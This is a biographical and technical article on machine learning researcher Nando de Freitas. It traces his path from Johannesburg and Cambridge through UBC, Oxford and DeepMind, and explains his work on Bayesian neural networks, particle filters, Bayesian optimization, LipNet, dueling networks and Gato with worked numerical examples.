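# Nando de Freitas: Career, Research and Public Views

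## Education in Johannesburg and Cambridge, and the Berkeley postdoc, 1991–2001

Nando de Freitas is a machine learning researcher who builds computer programs that learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. He received his doctorate from Cambridge in 2000 and was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1999 to 2001. His old Oxford University staff page, *Nando de Freitas*, lists him as a professor at the University of British Columbia from 2001 to 2014. He was a professor at Oxford from 2013 to 2017 and also worked for Google DeepMind from 2014. According to *Nando de Freitas*, a biography on the site of Khipu, a Latin American AI school he helped start, he joined DeepMind full time in 2017 and has been a vice president at Microsoft AI since September 2024. His early papers appear under the name J. F. G. de Freitas, where the J stands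 for João.

### Johannesburg

De Freitas was born in Zimbabwe, according to the Khipu biography. He left Mozambique as a war refugee and lived on Madeira, in a stone hut without water or electricity, while his parents worked elsewhere to pay off a debt. At eight he joined them in Venezuela. After high school he moved to South Africa, where he sold beer in the townships for a living and solved differential equations in his free time. He calls apartheid the worst thing he ever experienced, and he wanted to be the best student at his university partly to show racists that anyone could do it.

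De Freitas studied at the University of the Witwatersrand ("Wits") in Johannesburg. His UBC CV, *Education and Employment*, lists a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering (1991–1994) and a master's in control systems (1994–1996), both with distinction, and a prize for the best final-year student in his department.

De Freitas began working on neural networks in his final-year project. A neural network is a function built from many simple units, whose numerical weights a program adjusts until the outputs fit the data. In the Microsoft AI interview *Nando de Freitas* (2025), he recalls the topic as esoteric and says few people cared about it. He chose it because he wanted to know how brains work and what intelligence is. For the project, he built diagnostic tools for control valves in South African mines. He sold the ideas and made a little money, which let him stop selling beer. His master's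 thesis continued in this area, using neural networks for "system identification and fault detection", which means fitting a model to a machine's measured inputs and outputs and then checking whether the machine's behavior departs from the model.

He nearly stopped there because he thought getting a job was the responsible thing to do. In the interview he names two events that changed his mind. One was a conversation with a professor from Imperial College London, which left him thinking he could be as clever as people in Britain or America. The other came just after his father's murder, when his mother told him that his father had wanted him to go to graduate school. After many rejections, he got into Trinity College, Cambridge, where he started in 1996 on a combination of scholarships.

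### Distributions over weights

Ordinary neural network training looks for one good set of weights by adjusting them until the squared error between the network's outputs and the data stops shrinking. But many different functions can fit the same data. De Freitas opens his Cambridge thesis, *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks*, with a demonstration of this, fitting a second-order and a sixth-order polynomial to noisy points from a known curve. The sixth-order polynomial passes closer to the points but further from the true curve, and it goes badly wrong beyond the range of the data. It has fitted the noise, and nothing in the single fitted answer shows this.

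Bayesian inference keeps a probability for every possible value of an unknown and updates it as data arrive. For a network with weights w and data D, Bayes' rule reads

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D).

Here p(w) is the prior, what one believes about the weights beforehand; p(D | w) is the likelihood, how probable the data would be if those weights were right; and p(w | D) is the posterior, the updated belief. To predict an output y for a new input x, one averages over every network, each counted by its posterior probability:

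p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

Where the plausible networks agree, the prediction is firm. Where they scatter, the scatter is itself the measure of uncertainty.

The integral is hard to compute, and so is p(D), which is another integral over all the weights. Both have exact formulas for a straight line with bell-shaped noise and a bell-shaped prior. But a network's hidden units pass their inputs through an S-shaped curve, and then no exact formula exists, as *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks and Related Models* (Titterington, 2004) also notes. Brute force is impractical too, because a network with five inputs, five hidden units and one output has 36 weights, and trying just ten values of each would mean evaluating 10³⁶ networks. In the early 1990s, David MacKay had approximated the posterior by a single bell curve, which takes less computation. De Freitas objected that the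 posterior of a nonlinear model tends to have several peaks, and one bell curve can miss most of them.

A Monte Carlo method replaces the integral with an average over N random samples from the posterior. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N regardless of the number of weights, although de Freitas acknowledges in his thesis that the constant factor often depends on that number. Radford Neal had already used this approach in his Toronto thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*. De Freitas wanted to extend it to networks of unknown size and to data that arrive one observation at a time.

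For the first he used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the space of weights. At each step the program proposes a random move. In the simplest version, it always accepts a move to a more probable point, and accepts a move to a point half as probable half the time. This rule uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, so the intractable p(D) cancels. After enough steps, the walk visits each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The thesis used a variant, Peter Green's "reversible jump" algorithm, which can also add or delete units, so the size of the network is inferred from the data.

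The best evidence for de Freitas's method in the thesis comes from a standard benchmark, predicting the position of a robot arm's end from its two joint angles, with 200 training and 200 test examples. Noise in the data sets a floor of 0.005 on the mean squared error. His method reached 0.00502, compared with 0.00549 for Neal's best version and 0.00557 for MacKay's. He called this only slightly better and put more emphasis on robustness. When he changed the most sensitive setting of the prior a thousandfold, the error stayed between 0.00502 and 0.00505.

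### One update of a particle filter

For data that arrive in sequence the thesis uses particle filters, also called sequential Monte Carlo. A particle filter tracks a changing unknown with a set of weighted samples, the particles. When the unknown is a neural network, each particle is a complete network. (The word "weight" does double duty here. Below, "particle weight" means the probability attached to a sample.)

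The smallest possible network, y = wx, has one weight. Suppose three particles, w = 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, start with particle weights of one third each. The input is x = 2, the observed output is y = 2.2, and the measurement noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with standard deviation 0.5. Each particle predicts an output, and the filter scores the prediction by exp(−e²/2), where e is the prediction error divided by 0.5. The filter then divides each score by the total, 1.257.

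| Particle w | Prediction wx | Error | Score | New particle weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.056 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.923 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | −0.8 | 0.278 | 0.22 |

The new estimate of w is the weighted average, about 1.09, which is close to the 1.1 that would fit this one observation perfectly. The standard deviation of the particles has also fallen from 0.41 to 0.24, so the estimate is better and less uncertain.

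If the filter only repeated this step, one particle would soon hold nearly all the probability, leaving the others almost useless. The filter therefore resamples, drawing three new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights. On average, it draws the middle particle 2.2 times and the lowest 0.13 times. It then shifts each copy by a small random amount to try values that were not in the original set, before moving to the next observation.

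De Freitas tried this on option prices, using five pairs of contracts on the FTSE 100 share index in 1994. He compared it with the extended Kalman filter, an older method that keeps one best estimate with a bell curve around it. On the contract with a strike price of 2925, the error in predicting a call option's price the next day was 0.0783 for repeating the current price and 0.0761 for the standard Black–Scholes formula. A network trained with the Kalman filter had an error of 0.0414. The plain particle filter, with 1,000 particles, had an error of 0.0419, and it was also less accurate than the Kalman filter on the other four contracts. HySIR, a hybrid that combines sampling with Kalman-style gradient steps, had an error of 0.0394 with only ten particles and was more accurate than the Kalman filter on four of the five contracts.

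In *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods to Train Neural Network Models*, the journal version, de Freitas, Niranjan and colleagues (2000) reported that the new algorithm outperformed Kalman training on several problems. In the thesis, de Freitas was more guarded, calling the differences small and allowing that one could argue for the Kalman filter because it was simpler and faster. That seems the fairer reading of these figures, since most of the gain over Black–Scholes came from using a network at all. The stronger argument for particles was their flexibility, as they can handle noise with occasional large outliers. On a series of exchange rates between the German mark and the French franc, a version with such noise had the lowest error of the ten methods compared, though only about 4 per cent below the error of repeating the last price.

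### Supervisors and collaborators

Some biographical listings credit de Freitas with four doctoral advisers: Andrew Gee, Mahesan Niranjan, Christophe Andrieu and Arnaud Doucet. The list seems to come from his thesis acknowledgements, where he thanks "four people overseeing my work" without naming any of them as formal supervisor. He credits Gee with giving him room to explore while keeping him on a reasonable path, Niranjan with introducing him to sequential learning, and Andrieu and Doucet with teaching him about Monte Carlo methods. In a footnote, he says that Andrieu and Doucet's work strongly motivated his results on networks of unknown size. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry for Gee lists de Freitas as his student. Most likely, Gee was the supervisor, Niranjan had a supervisory role in the sequential work, and Andrieu and Doucet were close collaborators and mentors.

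He also thanks Neil Gordon for help when he was starting on particle filters. Gordon and two co-authors had published the "bootstrap filter" in 1993, and the resampling step in that paper made the method practical.

### Berkeley

In 1999 de Freitas joined the group of Stuart Russell, an artificial intelligence researcher at Berkeley. His CV lists a wide range of topics for his two years there, including computer vision, image retrieval and particle filtering. He also kept working with his Cambridge collaborators. *Robust Full Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks*, by Andrieu, de Freitas and Doucet, lists two of them at Cambridge and one at Berkeley.

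The best-known result of the period joined the two groups. Particle filters do poorly when the unknown has many parts, because the samples have to cover too large a space. Doucet, de Freitas and colleagues, in *Rao-Blackwellised Particle Filtering for Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, a paper of 2000 written with Russell and Kevin Murphy, offered a remedy for problems with the right structure. (A dynamic Bayesian network is a model of several hidden quantities that change over time and give rise to observations.) They split the hidden quantities into two groups, r and x, chosen so that anyone who knew the history of r could work out the probabilities for x exactly. By the chain rule of probability,

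p(r, x | y) = p(x | y, r) p(r | y).

The filter samples only r. Each particle carries one possible history of r and an exact formula for x, which the filter updates with a classical method such as the Kalman filter. The name comes from the Rao–Blackwell theorem in statistics, which also concerns replacing a random quantity with its exact average. Doucet and colleagues proved that the particle weights never vary more than those of an ordinary filter. Each particle takes more computation, so the method is worthwhile when x is very uncertain even after r is known.

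Their main example is a robot mapping a grid of black and white cells. Its colour sensor sometimes misreads, and its wheels sometimes slip. The robot has to estimate its position and the map together, because each depends on the other. For any given path, though, the cells are independent of one another, so the filter can use particles to sample only the paths and then exactly update the probability that each cell is black.

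In the test, a robot travelled along a corridor of eight cells and back. On the way out it got stuck in cell 4 for an extra step without detecting it, and it recovered its position only when it reached the end. A filter with 50 particles reproduced both the error and the recovery almost as the exact calculation did. A rival approximation, the Boyen–Koller algorithm in its simplest form, made errors because it ignored the correlations between map cells. On a ten-by-ten grid, which allows 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) maps, Doucet and colleagues reported good results with 100 particles but gave no error figures.

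The paper's two examples, the robot and a network that changes size halfway through a data stream, are small simulations, and neither includes a run of an ordinary particle filter. The claim to beat ordinary filters therefore rests almost entirely on the paper's proofs, which are general.

### The book and the tutorial

Statisticians, engineers and computer scientists had invented particle filters separately, under names such as bootstrap filters, condensation and survival of the fittest. Doucet, de Freitas and Gordon brought this work together in *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods in Practice*, which they edited for Springer in 2001. The book includes material from de Freitas's thesis, in the chapter *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for Neural Networks* (de Freitas, Andrieu and colleagues, 2001), and a chapter on the map-making robot by Murphy and Russell (2001). It became a standard reference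 for the field, and *Exploiting Causality for Selective Belief Filtering in Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2014) still cites it as the survey of particle filters.

In 2003, when he was already teaching in Vancouver, de Freitas published a tutorial on the other half of the thesis, *An Introduction to MCMC for Machine Learning*, with Andrieu, Doucet and Michael Jordan of Berkeley. The thesis contains an earlier tutorial, a thirty-page appendix that derives the algorithms from first principles for engineers and computer scientists, on the theory that people prefer tools they understand. Its running example is a distribution with two peaks ten units apart. De Freitas scatters a thousand samples evenly and moves each one at random under the acceptance rule. Within nine rounds, they have gathered into the two peaks in the right proportions. He then varies the size of the moves. If they are too short,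 the walk may find one peak and never reach the other. If they are too long, the algorithm rejects nearly every proposal and the walk hardly moves.

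## Professor at British Columbia and Oxford, 2001–2017

Accounts differ on whether de Freitas left the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver in 2013 or 2014. According to his UBC CV, he was a tenured full professor there until 2014 and stayed on as an adjunct. *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning* (Denil, Shakibi and colleagues, June 2013) lists him at both UBC and Oxford, so the two posts seem to have overlapped.

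His research in Vancouver began with Monte Carlo methods and moved towards choosing which experiments to run. To judge one way of controlling a robot by Monte Carlo, a program may have to simulate many runs and average the results, so trying thousands of ways would take too long. In 2007 de Freitas, Doucet and two colleagues published a method for robot planning that chooses each trial carefully. That year his students won a research competition at the graphics conference SIGGRAPH with "preference galleries", where the slow step is a person's judgement. The program shows someone a few animations, learns which ones they prefer, and uses the answers to choose what to show next.

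### Bayesian optimization

Both projects used Bayesian optimization, which searches for the best setting of an expensive process by modelling its results and choosing each next trial from the model. Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, set it out as a loop:

1. Fit a model to the results of all trials so far.
2. Score the candidate settings by how much each one can be expected to gain.
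3. Run the process at the setting with the highest score.
4. Add the result to the data and start again.

The usual model is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted result μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting x. The standard deviation is small near past trials and large far from them. The assumption is that similar settings give similar results. In the simplest version, the correlation between the results at x and x′ is exp(−½‖x − x′‖²), which is close to 1 for nearby settings and close to 0 for distant ones.

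The usual score is the expected improvement over f⁺, the best result so far. A trial that falls short of f⁺ counts as zero, since nobody has to use it. This gives

EI(x) = (μ(x) − f⁺) Φ(Z) + σ(x) φ(Z), with Z = (μ(x) − f⁺) / σ(x),

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(Z) is the area under it to the left of Z. Suppose the best result so far is 1.0 and there are three candidates:

| Setting | Predicted result μ | Uncertainty σ | Chance of beating 1.0 | Expected improvement |
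|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 0.1 | 84% | 0.108 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 42% | 0.153 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6% | 0.0004 |

The loop runs B next. B's predicted result is below the record, but uncertain enough that a large gain is possible. A would probably beat the record, though not by much. C is also more uncertain than A, but so unpromising that a trial would be wasted. The scoring takes many calculations, but they take little time compared with a drug trial or an hour of simulation.

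These ideas were decades old by 2010. In 1964, Harold Kushner had proposed a version that scored settings only by their chance of improvement, which in its plain form would pick A. Jonas Močkus and colleagues in the Soviet Union introduced expected improvement in the 1970s. Geologists used a similar method called kriging, named after a student who developed it at Witwatersrand, where de Freitas later studied. The tutorial brought these methods together for people in machine learning and added two applications.

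One application of Bayesian optimization was a simulated taxi on a simplified map of downtown Vancouver with 61 intersections. Fifteen numbers in the lowest level of its controller determined how it steered and used the throttle. The program tried 30 scattered settings of these numbers, then used Bayesian optimization to choose more. After about 50 more, the taxi could follow a route. This took about 80 trials, or 800 drives, because each trial averaged the results of ten drives. Testing every combination of just two values for each number would have taken 32,768 trials. The experiment compared only different versions of the Gaussian process, so it is evidence that the method works on such a problem, but not that it beats other optimizers.

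Brochu and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses of Bayesian optimization. It depends heavily on the assumptions built into its model, and there may be little data to check them. It looks only one step ahead and runs one trial at a time. It also gets harder as the number of settings grows. To guarantee a result within ε of the best, for a function whose slope never exceeds C, a search over d settings between 0 and 1 needs (C/2ε)ᵈ trials. If C/2ε is 10, that is a hundred trials for two settings and ten billion for ten. Bayesian optimization gives up this guarantee and relies on its model, but the model still has to cover a larger space as settings are added.

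### Random embeddings

De Freitas and his colleagues next tried to get around this in *Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings* (Wang, Hutter et al., 2013), which they later expanded for a journal. The paper starts from the observation that in many problems only a few of the settings matter, but nobody knows beforehand which ones.

If a function of two variables, x₁ and x₂, depends on only one of them, its optimum can be found by searching the diagonal where x₁ = x₂ instead of the whole square. Each variable takes every possible value somewhere on that line, so the line includes the best value of the important variable, whichever variable that is.

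The general method, REMBO, replaces the diagonal with a random plane. For D settings, it draws a matrix A with D rows and d columns of random numbers, where d is small. It then runs ordinary Bayesian optimization on a list y of d numbers and converts each y into a full list of settings, x = Ay. The group proved that if the function varies along only dₑ directions, and d is at least dₑ, then with probability 1 every value the function can take also occurs at some Ay. Each of these directions can combine several settings. Moving in the other directions doesn't change the function's value, so the plane only has to cover the few that matter, and a random plane almost surely does.

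The theorem assumes an unbounded search, but real settings have limits, so REMBO must search a finite region of y. The best point may lie outside that region. A larger region is more likely to contain it but takes longer to search.

The group tested this with the Branin function, a standard two-variable test problem, hidden among variables that had no effect. With 25 variables and 500 trials, ordinary Bayesian optimization did no better than random search, while REMBO did well. But in 13 of 50 runs with d = 2, the region did not contain the best point. The group then split the 500 trials among four independent random planes. The probability that all four would miss the best point was about 0.26⁴, or half a per cent, and the average distance from the best value fell from 0.74 to 0.0001.

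REMBO did just as well with a billion variables, all but two of which were irrelevant by construction. The group had also proved that adding irrelevant variables makes no difference to REMBO, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The method's practical value depends on how often real problems have so few important directions.

REMBO had different results in two practical tests. In the first, it tuned the 47 settings of lpsolve, a program for solving planning problems, on a problem about wildlife corridors. With d = 5, it significantly outperformed random search and ordinary Bayesian optimization and matched SMAC, a specialised tuning program. Its lead over ParamILS, another specialised program, was not statistically significant, and the test used only one problem.

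The second was a program for recognising body parts in depth images, modelled on the one in Microsoft's Kinect camera. All 14 of its settings seem to matter, contrary to REMBO's assumption. REMBO with d = 3 still beat random search and came close to human experts' results, but ordinary Bayesian optimization did better. Wang and colleagues warned against applying REMBO blindly.

Researchers have kept working on these problems. *Expected Coordinate Improvement for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2024) cites two papers from 2020 that revisited the method, one on choosing the region to search and one re-examining such embeddings in general. *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) still cites REMBO, alongside a 2024 paper by Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi titled "Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions". If that title holds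 generally, standard Bayesian optimization needed less improvement than it seemed to in 2013.

### Predicting a network's weights

By then de Freitas was returning to neural networks, the subject of his thesis. Deep learning, which is machine learning with networks of many layers, was advancing quickly. In a 2012 paper, he, Misha Denil and others used particle filters and Bayesian optimization, two of his older interests, to direct a deep network's attention while it tracked objects in high-definition video. On his UBC home page he conjectured that the right models, big data and a predictive theory of intelligence would lead to "very simple (yet extremely powerful) algorithms" for perception, movement and reasoning.

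*Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning* addressed the size of these networks. Companies trained the largest ones on many machines at once, which had to keep exchanging updated weights. Training ran 12 times faster on 81 machines than on one, but only about 14 times faster on 128. If a network learned fewer weights, the machines would have less to exchange.

Denil and colleagues noticed that many weights are redundant. In a network that recognises images, each unit in the first layer has one weight for every pixel, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar weights. One can therefore learn the weights at a few randomly chosen pixels, w_α, and predict the rest:

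w = kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹ w_α.

K holds the assumed similarities among the chosen pixels, k holds their similarities to all the pixels, and λ is a small constant that stabilises the calculation. A Gaussian process makes its predictions with the same formula, so the mathematics came from the work on Bayesian optimization. In deeper layers, which have no pixels, the group estimated similarity from how units varied together on the data.

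The first layer they used for handwritten digits had 784 inputs and 500 units, which makes 392,000 weights. If the program learned only 40 weights for each unit, it would learn 20,000, about 5 per cent of the total. The program computes the similarities once and never changes them, so machines can copy them without further coordination.

In the best case, the group predicted more than 95 per cent of a network's weights without losing accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, learning only a quarter of the weights had a negligible effect on accuracy. For reconstruction ICA, a single-layer method, they could predict somewhat more than half the weights before accuracy fell substantially. Learning both parts of the factored weight matrix, rather than fixing one, made networks worse. The experiments established that the redundancy exists, but they used small networks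 and standard test collections, so they didn't show that the method would speed up the giant networks that had motivated it.

### LipNet

At Oxford, de Freitas and Phil Blunsom led the computer science department's research in deep learning. Google DeepMind, which also employed de Freitas, supported some of the Oxford students. One result was LipNet, a program that turns silent video of a speaker's mouth into text. Earlier deep learning systems for lipreading had classified single words or fixed phrases. In *LipNet*, Assael, Shillingford and colleagues (2016) trained one network to produce whole sentences.

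LipNet takes in three seconds of video (75 frames), cropped to the mouth. Its first layers detect patterns across space and time, so they can pick up movement as well as shape. The next layers process the sequence forwards and backwards, so later frames can help interpret earlier ones. For every frame, the network then assigns a probability to each character and to a "blank".

The training data needs to include what the speaker said, but it doesn't need to mark the frame in which each letter occurred. The program merges repeated characters and then deletes blanks, so over three frames the word "am" can appear as aam, amm, _am, a_m or am_, where _ is a blank. Training raises the total probability of all five, regardless of which one fits the video. The group used the timing of words only to add clips of single words to the training set.

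The videos came from the GRID corpus, in which 34 people each read a thousand short sentences. The test measured the percentage of words the network got wrong, both for speakers who appeared in its training data and for four who did not.

| Method | Errors, new speakers | Errors, known speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing-impaired lipreaders (average of three) | 47.7% | not tested |
| Earlier recurrent-network design | 52.8% | 26.3% |
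| LipNet's design without patterns across time in its first layers | 26.7% | 11.6% |
| LipNet | 11.4% | 4.8% |

The third row shows that taking movement into account from the start more than halved the errors. LipNet's 95.2 per cent accuracy on known speakers was above the previous best of 86.4 per cent, which came from an easier task with isolated words.

GRID is much more restricted than ordinary speech. Every sentence has six words in a fixed order: a command, a colour, a preposition, a letter, a digit and an adverb, as in "set blue by A four please". The vocabulary has 51 words, and most positions allow only four. Someone who knew the pattern and guessed at random would get 19 per cent of the words right. LipNet's accuracy is also measured per word, so its accuracy on whole sentences is lower. If errors were independent and equally likely in every position, it would get about 74 per cent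 of sentences entirely right for known speakers and 48 per cent for new ones.

The comparison with people also needs care. The three lipreaders, members of the Oxford Students' Disability Community, learned the grammar and watched ten minutes of labelled video before the test, while LipNet trained on about 24 hours of such video. The result shows that a network can become very good at this particular task. Assael and colleagues named larger collections of sentences as the next step.

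### Filmed lectures

De Freitas won UBC's "incredible instructor" award in 2002, 2003, 2004 and 2009. His courses there included a Monte Carlo seminar, numerical algebra and machine learning, and his course list links to YouTube recordings of his undergraduate and graduate machine learning classes. The 2011 graduate course was meant to give students the tools to cope with a "data deluge".

His most-watched lectures on the academic video site VideoLectures are about Monte Carlo methods. By November 2025, a course of more than five hours, posted in March 2008, had 152,209 views, and a 2010 talk on sequential Monte Carlo had 43,575. His 2013 talk on random embeddings had 6,149. A view may last only a few minutes, so these figures are a better measure of reach than of learning.

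The Oxford course, *Machine Learning* (2014–2015), had 16 lectures. It started with fitting straight lines and worked up to back-propagation, which calculates how each weight affects a network's error. It then covered networks for images and sequences and ended with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. Students wrote their own networks in Torch, a programming framework then popular at Google and Facebook. One of their instructors was Brendan Shillingford, later a co-author of LipNet.

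The official synopsis included Boltzmann and Helmholtz machines, two older kinds of network, but none of the lectures was on either. Instead, two guests from DeepMind spoke about newer work, with Alex Graves covering handwriting generation and Karol Gregor covering image generation.

Oxford put the course's slides, exercises and videos on a public web page, and the first lecture appeared on YouTube in January 2015. In 2018, Open Culture recommended the course to general readers in *A Free Oxford Course on Deep Learning*.

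De Freitas also contributed to two efforts to teach the subject in regions with fewer courses, the Deep Learning Indaba in Africa and Khipu in Latin America. In his Microsoft AI interview, he says he helped lay their foundations and describes the work as a way to give back after the teachers who had helped him.

### Students and postdocs

Ziyu Wang wrote his master's thesis at UBC on a Monte Carlo method, led the work on random embeddings at Oxford, and much later moved to Microsoft. Misha Denil also took his master's at UBC and began a doctorate there, and by 2013 he was publishing from Oxford. Masrour Zoghi, who co-wrote the random embeddings paper, went to Amsterdam for his doctorate.

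After a doctorate at Cambridge, Shakir Mohamed came to Vancouver on a junior fellowship from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). Like de Freitas, he had studied engineering at Witwatersrand. After the fellowship he joined DeepMind, according to his biography at Imperial College London. Among the other postdocs on de Freitas's alumni page, Ben Marlin became a professor at the University of Massachusetts and Jo-Anne Ting became a researcher at Bosch.

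Two students, Eric Brochu and Mike Klaas, went into business with de Freitas. They developed some of the ideas behind Zite, a company they spun off from the university. CNN bought Zite and used its technology for a service called CNN Trends.

### Honours

In 2009 CIFAR made de Freitas a fellow in its programme on neural computation and perception, which later became Learning in Machines & Brains. CIFAR lists him as an associate fellow of that programme. In 2010 he received the Young Researcher Award from MITACS, a Canadian network for applied mathematics, and gave his award talk on big data.

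De Freitas won UBC's Charles A. McDowell Award, one of the university's most prestigious research prizes, which goes to an outstanding young faculty member. CIFAR dates the award to 2013 and his Oxford page dates it to 2012. Either year is defensible because UBC Computer Science announced the 2012 prize in January 2013, in *Nando de Freitas Receives 2012 Charles McDowell Award*. Later that year, the original conference paper on random embeddings won a distinguished paper award at IJCAI, a major artificial intelligence conference.

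In February 2014 Google gave him a Faculty Research Award for his work on deep learning. In October it bought Dark Blue Labs, a company he had helped spin off from Oxford.

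## Google DeepMind and "the game is over", 2014–2024

De Freitas joined DeepMind through Google's purchase of Dark Blue Labs, which was less than a year old. He had founded the company with Phil Blunsom and two Oxford graduates, Edward Grefenstette and Karl Moritz Hermann, to enable computers to understand human languages. St Hugh's College's *Professor Blunsom part of collaboration with Google DeepMind* dates the announcement to 22 October 2014. Google did not disclose the price. Global Venturing's *Oxford spin-outs in deep thought* put it in the tens of millions of pounds, a figure that apparently also covered Vision Factory, a second Oxford company in the same deal.

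According to the University of Oxford, Grefenstette and Hermann moved to DeepMind full time, while the two professors divided their time between the company and the university. DeepMind also recruited three doctoral students, including Ziyu Wang and Misha Denil, and Google gave a seven-figure sum to two Oxford departments. Datanami's *Machine Learning Gets a Boost from Google* (2014) reported that the founders would lead efforts to help machines understand what users say to them. De Freitas's two best-known papers from his first years at DeepMind are instead about video games and simple computer programs.

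Sources give him several titles at DeepMind. Two undated pages date from his time as an Oxford professor. His Oxford Sparks profile calls him a senior staff research scientist, and his Oxford staff page, which mentions an award from mid-2016, calls him a lead research scientist. According to the Khipu biography, he went full time in 2017 as a principal scientist. Cuthbertson's May 2022 report for the Independent, *‘The Game is Over’*, called him DeepMind's research director, as did O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks*.

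### Dueling networks

The Oxford staff page also lists two best paper awards from 2016, at the machine learning conferences ICML and ICLR. The ICML paper was about reinforcement learning, which DeepMind had already used to train networks to play Atari games. Those networks learned to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward a player can expect after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. The program then usually takes the action with the highest Q.

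Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, started from the observation that the choice of action often hardly matters. In the driving game Enduro, steering left or right is only important when a car is close. Their network therefore splits into two streams. One estimates V(s), the value of the situation, and the other estimates A(s, a), the advantage of each action. The last layer combines them:

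Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (average of A over all actions).

If the situation is worth 10 and three actions have advantages of 1, −1 and 3, the average advantage is 1, and the Q values are 10, 8 and 12.

Without the subtraction, the value and the advantages could not be separated, because different combinations give the same totals. A value of 10 with advantages of 1, −1 and 3 gives 11, 9 and 13, and so does a value of 5 with advantages of 6, 4 and 8. Networks that used the plain sum performed poorly. The group also considered subtracting the largest advantage, which would make V exactly the value of the best action. They chose to subtract the average because it made training more stable, although it leaves V off by a constant.

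The split helps because every update improves V, which all the actions share, whereas an ordinary Q-network updates only the value of the action just taken. In a small maze with five actions, both designs learned at about the same speed. When the group added actions that did nothing, for a total of 10 and then 20, the dueling network learned faster.

The main test compared the dueling network with an ordinary one of roughly the same size, trained in the same way, on 57 Atari games. The settings were the same for every game, and the only input was the pixels and the score. The dueling network did better on 43 games and reached human level on 42. Its median score was 151.5 per cent of a human player's, against 132.6 per cent for the ordinary network.

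Much of that lead in the median depended on how the games began. Atari games are deterministic, so a program can do well by memorising moves from a familiar start. When the group started games at points taken from a human expert's play, the dueling network's median was 117.1 per cent, against 114.1 per cent. It still led clearly on the mean, by 343.8 per cent to 302.8 per cent. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

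### Programs that call programs

In the ICLR paper *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (2015), de Freitas and his colleague Scott Reed built a network that runs a program by calling smaller programs. At each step, the network receives input from its surroundings and produces three outputs: the program to call next, the arguments to pass to it, and the probability that the current program has finished. If that probability exceeds one half, control returns to the program that made the call. Each program is stored as a short list of numbers in a memory, so all the programs share one network.

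To add 96 and 125, for example, the program ADD calls ADD1 to deal with the rightmost column. Since 6 + 5 = 11, ADD1 writes a 1 and calls CARRY, which puts another 1 in the carry row, one place to the left. ADD then calls LSHIFT to move the pointers left, and starts on the next column.

The main test was bubble sort, which repeatedly sweeps across a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Reed and de Freitas trained the network on 1,216 worked examples with lists of 2 to 20 digits. It could then sort lists of up to about 60 digits. Beyond that, its pointers took the wrong number of steps, which suggests that it was miscounting. A standard recurrent network with the same number of layers and units failed on lists longer than 25. The new network needed eight examples to sort lists of 20 almost perfectly, while the standard network needed more than 250.

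One network learned to sort, add, and turn a 3D model of a car to a chosen angle, using 21 subprograms across the three tasks. It did about as well as separate networks for each task, though accuracy on addition fell from 100 to 97 per cent. Reed and de Freitas then froze the network and added a program that finds the largest number in a list. The network learned this program perfectly and did no worse on the older tasks.

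The training examples recorded every call in the algorithm, so the network did not have to discover how to sort. The experiment shows that a network can learn a procedure from a few demonstrations and apply it to inputs much longer than those it was trained on. Reed and de Freitas defended such detailed teaching by saying it is why people send children to school.

### Gato

Reed and de Freitas returned to the idea of one network for many tasks in Gato, which DeepMind unveiled in May 2022. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022) describes how a single network was trained to play games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm, using the same weights for every task. Gato is a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, which predicts the next item (or "token") in a sequence from the ones before it, so the researchers had to turn every kind of data into one sequence.

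| Data | Form in the sequence |
|---|---|
| Text | Pieces of words, numbered 0 to 31,999 |
| Images | Patches of 16 × 16 pixels, in reading order |
| Button presses | Whole numbers from 0 to 1,023 |
| Joint positions and torques | 1,024 bins, numbered 32,000 to 33,023 |

For a robot joint, the program first scales the reading to between −1 and 1. A scaled reading of 0.25 then falls in bin 640 and becomes token 32,640. Each moment of a game or robot task goes into the sequence as observations, then a separator, then actions. During training, the network minimises

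L = −Σ m(l) log p(s_l | s_1, …, s_{l−1}),

where s_l is the token at position l, and m(l) is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. Gato is therefore penalised for a wrong word or a wrong move, but not for failing to predict what it will see next. When it plays a game, it produces an action one token at a time, the game returns a new screen, and the cycle repeats.

Gato has 1.2 billion parameters, which was small for a language model even then. The group kept it that small so that it could control a real robot without delay. It trained on 604 tasks, of which 596 were control tasks and eight were collections of text and images. For most control tasks, Gato learned by imitating recordings of specialist programs trained by reinforcement learning. On a scale where a random player gets 0 and the specialist gets 100, Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks.

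Gato's generality made it weaker at Atari games. It matched or beat the average human on 23 of them, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44. Reed and colleagues took this as a sign that a larger Gato would do better. They had some evidence, since performance rose steadily across three model sizes from 79 million to 1.18 billion parameters, but they compared the sizes only on tasks in the training data.

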